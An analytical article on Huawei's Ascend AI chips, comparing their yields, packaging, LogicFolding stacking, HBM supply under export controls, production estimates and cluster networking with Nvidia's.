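Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip. If 70% of these dies are good, then D = −ln(0.70) / 137, or about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. An 800-square-millimetre die from the same factory would contain 2.08 defects on average, and the yield would be exp(−2.08), or about 12%.

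The formula may also explain why Huawei made its dies smaller. The Ascend 910C had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of the dies used in these chips. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its dies are about 400 square millimetres. At the defect density in the example, the smaller size raises the yield from 18% to 35%.

Two small dies are also much cheaper than one large one. Huawei would use about 2,270 square millimetres of wafer to get 800 square millimetres of working logic from 400-square-millimetre dies, compared with about 6,420, nearly three times as much, from a single 800-square-millimetre die. Small dies waste less wafer because a defect ruins only one of them, and the factory can test them before joining them.

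These numbers are illustrative, because SMIC does not publish its yields and the 70% is an assumption. A defect also doesn't always make a die unusable. Huawei lists the 950DT in versions with 36, 32 or 28 cores, so it can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a slower model.

The second option is to put more dies into each package. This avoids the yield problem of large dies but creates another in assembly. Suppose a package has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and the factory attaches each part successfully 98% of the time. Only about 82% of the packages will work (0.98 to the tenth power), and each failure wastes good dies and expensive memory. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei's earlier chips. Larger packages have more parts, so each part's success rate has to rise to keep the overall yield the same.

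Packaging is one of China's stronger areas. Chipmakers around the world have for decades sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. But Nvidia is expanding its packages too. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. The maximum die size is about 850 square millimetres, so the 2028 package would be almost 12,000 square millimetres.

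Huawei's new roadmap calls for a 3.6-fold increase in FP8 speed from the 950 to the 970. The move to N+4 contributes a factor of about 1.2, because the 960 will stay on N+3 and density rises only with the 970. The remaining factor of 3 has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies per package, perhaps with some help from better design and higher clock speeds. This would be difficult for packaging lines to achieve in two years, and Epoch AI considers them one of the main risks to the plan.

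### Lower-precision arithmetic

The same roadmap raises FP4 speed 7-fold, about twice the gain at FP8. The extra factor of 2 comes from the design of the arithmetic units. FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 on the 950 and about four times as fast on the 960PR and the 980. Because 4-bit circuits are small, a designer can add a lot of FP4 speed with little extra silicon. Somala and Bye think Huawei is probably following the direction leading AI models are taking.

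This helps only with work that tolerates 4-bit numbers. Answering users' requests often does, but training has generally used 8-bit or 16-bit formats. Huawei's plans for the 960 reflect this division. The 960PR, for prefill, gets the doubled FP4 speed, which is twice what observers had expected, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The 960DT, the version for training, is no faster at FP4 than the original 960.

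The 960PR also has little memory bandwidth for its computing speed. It can do about 3,300 FP4 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with about 1,700 for the B300 and 500 for the 950DT. Unless a program uses each byte thousands of times, the arithmetic units will spend much of their time idle. Prefill can reuse data that much, but decode usually can't. The 4 to 1 ratio between Rubin and the 960PR therefore applies only to the prefill part of inference.

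### LogicFolding: stacking layers of logic

Huawei's long-term answer to its lack of EUV is a method it calls LogicFolding. A circuit is divided between two dies, which are bonded one on top of the other to work as a single chip. The transistors are no smaller, but nearly twice as many fit in the same area.

Stacking also shortens the wires. A signal that would have crossed the die on a long horizontal wire can travel a very short distance up or down instead. A chip's slowest path limits its clock speed, so shorter paths allow a faster clock. The chip also needs fewer of the small amplifiers that keep signals strong on long wires.

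Later, Huawei hopes to put memory directly on top of logic. In today's packages, data enters and leaves a logic die through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area and arithmetic speed but only doubles its perimeter. Memory bonded to the face of the die would connect across its whole area, so bandwidth could grow as fast as arithmetic speed.

The connections between layers have to be very dense. HBM stacks use balls of solder, which are too large and too far apart for this. LogicFolding uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly. HardverFokusz.hu puts the number of these bonds at more than 50 million.

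Deng (2026), in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*, reported in July that the Kirin chip for Huawei's next Mate phone would be the first to use the method. According to Huawei, this chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and can run at a 13% higher clock speed.

The last two gains don't occur together. Huawei measured the power saving by comparing the new chip at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts with the old one at 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts, settings at which it considers their performance equal. It measured the higher clock speed at 1.1 volts. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so the lower settings alone would cut power by about 39%, which is nearly the whole saving. If the performance is equal, folding still made those lower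 settings possible, but a designer who wants more speed will have to give up much of the saving.

The first objection to the idea was that heat from one layer has to escape through the other. Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, answered it in a paper in September. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises her argument that much of a modern chip's power goes into moving signals along wires, so shorter wires reduce the heat at its source. He Tingbo also reports that the folded Kirin runs cooler than its flat predecessor.

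That is good evidence for phones, but AI chips are a much harder case because they produce more heat per unit of area. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.07 watts per square millimetre for a die the size of the Kirin 9020. An AI chip that draws 500 watts with 800 square millimetres of logic produces about 0.6 watts per square millimetre, nearly nine times as much. Stacking two such layers would double that figure unless folding also halved the power.

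Yield is the other difficulty. By the formula above, folding a given circuit into two halves does not itself lower yield, because each half has half the area and the chance that both are good is the same as the chance that the flat version would have been. Bonding the halves together, however, adds some failures.

Huawei could get a faster chip by stacking two full-size dies, but low yields become a problem if it bonds whole wafers together, because it cannot pair good dies with good ones. With the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work (0.7 × 0.7), but fewer than 2% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei could test the dies first and bond only the good ones, but it would have to place them one at a time, and each half of a circuit folded across two dies is hard to test separately. Even on the phone chip, Huawei folds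 only the most critical parts.

Export controls hinder hybrid bonding less than lithography. Chinese firms can still buy most of the machines they need for it, and YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, already uses the technique in flash memory. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 45% of its sales in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. But controls cover some of the tools for etching and filling the vertical connections through a die, and Huawei will need more of those connections if it stacks three or more layers.

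Huawei may need a third layer of transistors fairly soon. Its roadmap raises the density of Kirin chips from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then to 400 million in 2031, which Huawei equates with a 1.4 nm process. At the 155 million of the flat chip from 2025, two layers can hold at most about 310 million. To reach 400 million, Huawei would have to add layers, pack each layer more densely, or both. (The 155 million figure is well above the 113 million that Epoch AI gives for N+3, so Huawei and Epoch AI probably count differently, and the Kirin figures can't be compared directly with TSMC's.) Even if Huawei reached its target, the chip would use more power and cost more than one from a true 1.4 nm process.

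No Ascend chip up to the 980 in 2029 will use LogicFolding, and the first to use it should be the Ascend 990 in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly have stacked logic made on TSMC's A16 process. With two layers of A16, Feynman would have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for the Ascend 970, and Nvidia's lead in density would grow from about 2 to 1 to nearly 4 to 1. The lead would be smaller if Nvidia made one of the layers on an older process, as AMD does with its own stacked chips.

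## Why China makes fewer AI chips

Slower chips account for only part of the gap in production. Huawei will also make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### The scarcest part sets the total

A finished AI chip needs working logic dies, stacks of HBM and a place on a packaging line. A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest sets the total:

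finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity)

Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. With 10 million good dies and 4 million stacks, Huawei could assemble 500,000 packages and would have 9 million dies left over. If 80% of the packages worked, it would have 400,000 chips to sell.

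### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Many of Huawei's logic dies have come from TSMC, even though American rules bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the rules in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, forecast that Huawei would use up these dies by mid-2026.

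SMIC can now replace them. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity for 7 nm and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 140 Ascend 950 dies. If 35% of the dies work, as in the yield example in the previous section, and 80% of the packages do, each wafer yields about 20 chips. Huawei would need about 6,250 wafers a month to make 1.5 million chips a year, roughly a tenth of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026.

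SMIC needs the rest of its capacity for phone chips and other customers, but it could shift some of it to the Ascend. Huawei is also building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make enough logic dies in 2026 for over 5 million 910Cs, but enough HBM for at most 300,000.

### The HBM rule and the stockpile

To make HBM, a factory etches vertical holes through ordinary memory dies, fills them with copper, grinds the wafers down to a few tens of micrometres and stacks the dies 8 or 12 high. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer succeeds 97% of the time, about 78% of 8-layer stacks will work but only 69% of 12-layer ones.

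Chinese companies were late to start making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Huawei relied on South Korean suppliers. On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China, and companies had to comply fully by 31 December. The press had reported on the plan for months, so Chinese buyers had time to stock up. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western designers of AI chips, shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. They estimate that China bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in total.

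Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used them to make about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, but at a packaging yield of 80% Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough at the same yield for another 280,000 910Cs, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish in 2026.

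The rule also has a gap. It restricts HBM sold by itself, but whether it restricts a chip package depends on the processor, not the memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on smugglers who exploit this. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful in data centres. The packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code, and couriers take them into mainland China. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and discard the processors, and many stacks crack or warp along the way. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and both Korean companies told The Information that they follow the export rules.

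Prices also suggest a severe shortage. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, cost about $4,000 in November 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. AI chipmakers have passed on some of the cost. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei's indicated price for the 950DT rose 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Four stacks at the broker's price would cost $16,000, or more than 40% of Huawei's price. Huawei's price is also nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, and close to the roughly $40,000 price of Nvidia's much faster B300.

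Two pieces of evidence suggest that HBM limits Huawei more than logic dies do. In trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. And, according to Stan, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory for the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027. High HBM prices alone don't prove that memory is the tighter limit, because HBM is scarce worldwide.

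### CXMT's planned expansion

CXMT has plenty of factory space but uses little of it for HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, combined the company's stock-market filings with their own model of the memory industry to forecast its capacity:

| End of year | Total wafers a month | Wafers a month for HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
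| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production faster. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory more profitable than HBM, and CXMT, which sells almost entirely ordinary memory, had an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues' forecast already assumes that the government will push the company towards HBM. A stronger push could produce more HBM than the table shows, but CXMT would first have to install the etching and stacking equipment and learn to use it with good yields.

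CXMT is also behind on quality. It has started trial production of HBM3E and could begin mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Nvidia's Rubin already uses the next generation, HBM4.

It also takes time to turn memory wafers into finished AI chips. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity rises steadily, CXMT would start roughly 100,000 wafers in that period, compared with 360,000 if it ran at its year-end rate all year.

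### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up Huawei's output by source of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
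| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 0.58 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. It estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly B300s and Rubins. At an average of about 3.9 H100e per chip, that comes to 23 million H100e. This is about 26 times 880,000, hence the ratio of roughly 25 to 1. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, it would make 6% as much compute as Nvidia, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

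Half of Huawei's chips in this estimate contain no HBM. The 950PR's bandwidth is close to that of LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. An apparent photograph of the chip also shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Huawei describes the memory as a type of HBM, HiBL 1.0, but Reuters notes that the company has not disclosed who makes it or how. Either way, the 950PR has less than half the H100's memory bandwidth. It accounts for over 40% of Huawei's total, so the total probably overstates how useful the chips are for decode and training.

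Huawei is still making the older 910C because its stockpiled HBM doesn't fit the newer 950DT. The stockpile is mostly 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, while even the smaller version of the 950DT needs 24-gigabyte stacks of faster memory. The 430,000 910Cs include the 280,000 from the stockpile calculation. Huawei can make the other 150,000 because smuggled HBM went into some of the 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

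The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM could be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Even without those chips, Huawei would make about 760,000 H100e, and the ratio would rise only to about 30 to 1.

The estimate of smuggled HBM is the least reliable. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's products, treated the excess as smuggling, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 each. The Shenzhen broker's price works out to over $100 a gigabyte. If the distributors also charged more than $15, the same revenue would represent less memory. A lower estimate would matter little for the 80,000 950DTs, which supply about 5% of Huawei's compute, but it could also reduce the number of 910Cs.

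### Production with only Chinese HBM

The stockpile will soon run out, so Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, that would be only the 240,000 950DTs in the third row of the table, or about 120,000 H100e. Nvidia's lead would then be nearly 200 to 1. By 2028, the lead would fall to about 100 to 1, as Huawei's output rises to just under 1 million H100e and Nvidia's to nearly 100 million.

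This estimate also leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese, so it likely understates what China could make without foreign memory. Including the 950PR gives about 500,000 H100e for 2026 and a ratio of 46 to 1.

Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

compute gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

Usable HBM is what remains after losses in making the memory and attaching it to chips. The same method works for memory bandwidth:

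| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The first factor shrinks because CXMT and XMC make much more HBM and waste less of it. Huawei won't get all of that increase. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others make more of their own chips. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM also falls, from 52% to 44%.

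The second factor grows mainly because Nvidia will have moved to Rubin Ultra, a faster version of Rubin. Huawei's roadmap also increases it. The Ascend 960DT has twice the FP8 speed of the 950DT but three times the memory, 288 gigabytes instead of 96. When HBM is the scarce part, Huawei therefore gets a third less compute from the same HBM supply by making 960DTs instead of 950DTs.

If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2026, and enough logic dies to go with it, it would trail Nvidia by a factor of only 2.7. Under the same conditions in 2028, it would trail by a factor of 9. The HBM controls therefore restrict Huawei's output more than any other controls do now, but by 2028 the limits on chipmaking tools, which keep each chip slow, matter more. HBM supply still limits how many chips Huawei can make in 2028 in this model.

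Large-scale smuggling would not close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei could instead put more logic next to each gigabyte of memory, but then it might run short of wafers from SMIC.

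The figures for 2028 depend heavily on how much HBM Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, a chip it hasn't released. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but early reports said 1 terabyte and later ones as little as 192 gigabytes. At 1 terabyte, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory. Its advantage in compute per gigabyte would drop to a little over 2, and its overall lead to roughly 25 to 1. The fall in Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the more reliable of the two trends.

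### Cambricon and the other Chinese designers

Huawei made about half of China's AI chips in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives these shipments, from the research firm TrendForce:

| Designer | AI chips shipped in China, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 |
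| Hygon | 83,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 |
| Others | 133,000 |

The list totals about 1.64 million chips. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If that rate holds for the whole list, the total would be about 3 million, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for Huawei would again be half of it.

Huawei's share of compute is larger than its share of chips because most of the other chips are slower. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Cambricon's 590 at 80% of the speed of Nvidia's A100, which makes it about a quarter of an H100e. If all 830,000 non-Huawei chips were that fast, they would provide about 200,000 H100e, a little over a third of the roughly 550,000 that Huawei made in 2025.

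Adding them to the comparison with Nvidia would hardly change the ratio, because the United States also has other chip designers. McGuire estimates that Google's TPUs alone add 34% to Nvidia's computing power.

Cambricon may become more important. Its target for 2026 was 300,000 chips, and its next chip, the 690, is much faster. According to a research note from the broker Guohai Securities, the 690 has been in mass production since early 2026 and runs at over 700 trillion operations per second at FP16, or about 0.7 H100e. If Cambricon made 300,000 of them, it would produce about a quarter as much compute as Huawei. But the 690 also uses HBM, so Cambricon faces the same shortage. Reuters reported in September that Cambricon had raised the 690's indicated price by 20% to 30%.

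Smaller chip designers are selling all they can make. According to one of Reuters' sources, Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips, partly by handing over chips it had meant to use itself. Internet companies are also relying more on chips they design themselves. Deng reports that TrendForce forecasts these chips will make up 23% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 20% in 2025.

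### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

| Estimate | Huawei, 2025 | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) | | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 6.75 million |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 6.75 million |
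| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |

The higher figures for 2025 now look right. McGuire based the median case on the top of the range in public reports at the time and called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, but TrendForce later counted 812,000. The Commerce Department's figure may be low because it left out chips with TSMC dies, but it is hard to be sure without knowing how officials arrived at it.

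Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips for 2026, about a fifth as many as Epoch AI. They assumed that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, leaving only Chinese HBM, and they ruled out slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Their forecast is therefore comparable to the 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's table that use Chinese HBM. Nearly all of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the 950PR and from foreign memory that lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected.

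In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes a third more chips than Epoch AI estimates, but both sources give Huawei about 4% of Nvidia's output when measured in compute. This is partly because McGuire also expected Nvidia to make more chips. In McGuire's median case, the share is just under 3%.

Huawei doesn't publish its production figures. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which supports Epoch AI's total but not necessarily its split by memory. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) that the Ascend now outsells Nvidia's chips in China. The claim is based on Huawei's own data, and the company concedes that Nvidia's share there is hard to measure. Xu acknowledges that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand even in China, and says it is prioritizing Chinese customers over expansion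 abroad.

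## Connecting chips and training models on Huawei hardware

Huawei tries to make up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. This cannot relieve the chip shortage, but several weak chips can do the work of one strong one if the links between them are fast and the software keeps them all busy.

### What chips exchange during training

A frontier model is far too large for one chip. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Training software typically also keeps three 32-bit numbers for every parameter, bringing the total to about 22 terabytes. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so storing all this would take 175 chips, not counting intermediate results.

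Developers therefore split the work across chips, usually in several ways at once:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text to learn from. After each step, the groups average their parameter changes.
- Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications across chips, which then have to combine their partial results in every layer of the model.
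- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next.
- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate blocks of parameters ("experts") but use only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back.

These methods move very different amounts of data. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on network design, analysed the traffic of one of the company's mixture-of-experts models. Tensor parallelism accounted for 53% of the traffic, a related method that splits long texts across chips for 44%, and data, pipeline and expert parallelism together for about 3%.

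Each of the roughly 5,000 tensor-parallel exchanges in that model moved 360 megabytes. One after another, they would take about 2 seconds over a link that carries 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s), but 18 seconds at 100 GB/s. A chip can sometimes do other work during an exchange, but often its next calculation depends on the result, so the chip sits idle.

Chips also lose time waiting for each other. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, found that communication took 52% of the time when training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910Cs with a standard setup. Pipeline transfers carry little data but made up 37% of the communication time, largely because chips were waiting for an earlier stage to finish.

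### Nvidia's racks and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, the NVL72, connects its chips with copper cables. The network is non-blocking, which means all 72 chips can each send 900 GB/s to the others at the same time. Each chip can send only 100 GB/s outside the rack, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) describes its layout. Twelve racks hold 48 servers with 8 chips each, and four central racks hold only switches. Each server has 7 switch chips, each with 16 links to the central racks. That takes 112 central switches (7 × 16), each with 48 ports, one for every server. A server can therefore send data to other racks as fast as its own chips can exchange it, and this network is also non-blocking. According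 to Huawei, bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one.

| | NVL72 (Blackwell) | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 8,192 |
| Total rated speed | About 180 H100e | About 290 H100e | About 4,200 H100e |
| Bandwidth per chip, one direction | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s into the network |
| Links | Copper | Copper within racks, optical between them | Optical over longer distances |
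| Can all chips communicate at full speed at once? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power | About 150 kW | About 550 kW | |

CloudMatrix has less than half as much bandwidth per chip as the NVL72, but its chips are slower and have less data to send. Relative to its chips' rated speed, it has about 50% more bandwidth than the NVL72. This is a big improvement on Huawei's earlier systems. An older Epoch AI analysis found that Nvidia's links were over ten times as fast as the PCIe 4.0 connections used with the 910C.

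CloudMatrix's main drawback is its power use. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or roughly 550 kilowatts each. An NVL72 draws about 150 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per chip. A CloudMatrix system therefore has 1.6 times the rated speed of an NVL72 but draws about 3.7 times the power.

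The Ascend 950 should reduce this penalty, at least for inference. In Cunningham's model, a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, the server version of Nvidia's B300, while a 910C uses about three times as much. These are calculations from specifications, not measurements.

### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

Huawei has scheduled its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the fourth quarter of 2026. It should connect 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. A non-blocking network for so many chips would be impractical, so Huawei plans a hierarchy with the strongest links between neighbours. According to Epoch AI, the hierarchy connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and 8 pods in the full system.

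Huawei advertises 1 terabyte per second (TB/s) of bandwidth per chip, which isn't directly comparable to the slightly lower figure Nvidia advertises for Blackwell. Nvidia's figure is the speed at which a chip can reach the rest of its rack even when every other chip is sending too. Huawei advertises injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can put data into the network over all its links combined. How fast that data reaches a distant chip depends on every link along the way and the other traffic on those links.

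Suppose, for illustration, that the links leaving a 1,024-chip pod can carry a quarter of the data its chips can send. One chip sending alone might get its full 1 TB/s to another pod, but if all the chips send to other pods at once, each gets 250 GB/s. Outsiders can't calculate the real fraction because Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth between pairs of chips or the bisection bandwidth, which is the total capacity between two halves of the system.

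In the mesh that Liao and colleagues describe, chips within a rack mostly connect to each other directly instead of through a switch. Each chip's bandwidth is divided among these links, so even neighbours can't exchange data at the full rate over one link. If a rack has 8 boards of 8 chips, and each chip connects to the 7 others on its board and to one on each of the other 7 boards, each chip has 14 direct neighbours. Splitting 1 TB/s equally among them would give each link about 70 GB/s. To send data to one neighbour faster than that, the system has to route some of it through other chips.

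Liao and colleagues argue that the mesh suits training well because the heavy tensor-parallel traffic usually stays within groups of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. In their experiments, the mesh was at most 7% slower than a non-blocking network. It also needed 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules, and gave about twice the performance for the money. These are Huawei's own results, and they depend on software that assigns each part of the training job to the right chips.

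They also make it less clear what the other 8,000 chips are for. If most of the traffic stays within 64 chips, it already fits within an NVL72. Huawei needs larger groups than Nvidia, because it takes about 210 Ascend 910Cs or 310 Ascend 950s to match the rated speed of 64 Blackwell chips, but CloudMatrix is already large enough for that.

Larger systems also fail more often. If each link fails once every five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a failure about every 26 minutes. Training keeps all the chips synchronized, so one failure can stop the whole run until the software finds the fault and restarts from a saved copy. Huawei's mesh includes a spare 65th chip in every rack and can route data around broken links. Its short copper cables are also more reliable than optical ones. Still, Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with 72-chip racks, and a SuperPoD has over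 a hundred times as many chips.

Nvidia is also enlarging its systems. The Rubin version of the NVL72 doubles the bandwidth per chip to 1.8 TB/s, and Nvidia plans a 576-chip system for Rubin Ultra, which has reportedly slipped to 2028. The SuperPoD's lead in size will shrink, but Huawei plans a 15,488-chip successor for late 2027.

### Mixture-of-experts models on large pods

Large pods are most useful for mixture-of-experts models, especially during inference. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from January 2025, has 256 experts in most of its layers and sends each token to 8 of them and to a shared expert that every token uses. For the decode stage, DeepSeek spread the model over 144 Nvidia H800s, with each chip holding two of the 256 experts and a copy of the shared one. Zuo and colleagues used 320 Ascend dies (160 chips) and put only one expert on each die.

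Spreading the experts across more chips helps because each chip reads fewer parameters from memory at every step. One R1 expert takes up roughly 2.6 gigabytes across all layers at 8 bits per parameter. A 910C die has about 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and can read one expert in 1.6 milliseconds. An H800 has about twice the bandwidth but takes 2.3 milliseconds to read its three experts.

Expert parallelism requires more communication because almost every token has to leave its chip, but the messages are fairly small. In the traffic analysis by Liao and colleagues, an expert-parallel transfer was about 10 megabytes, compared with 360 megabytes for a tensor-parallel one. Links with modest bandwidth can handle these transfers if their latency is low.

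In Zuo and colleagues' tests, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for an H800. This is good evidence that system design can offset a slower chip in inference. But the comparison probably favours Huawei, because DeepSeek's figure is an average from its live service, while Huawei chose the length of its test prompts. Huawei also stresses tokens per unit of rated speed, which makes a slow chip look efficient at a job that depends mainly on memory. The H800 is also a weakened version of a 2022 design.

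The benefit is smaller in training. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that expert parallelism took only 14.5% of communication time on CloudMatrix, which suggests that Huawei's network handles it well. But nearly all of the remaining 85.5% went to tensor, data and pipeline parallelism.

### CANN and CUDA

Researchers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch. The chip maker's software then turns each operation into a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Nvidia's CUDA has a large collection of well-tuned kernels, partly because leading AI companies have run demanding workloads on it for years and reported what was slow.

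Huawei's CANN dates from 2018 and has the same basic parts: a driver, a runtime that schedules work, and libraries of kernels. It also has a PyTorch adapter. Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing programs to CANN as nearly effortless.

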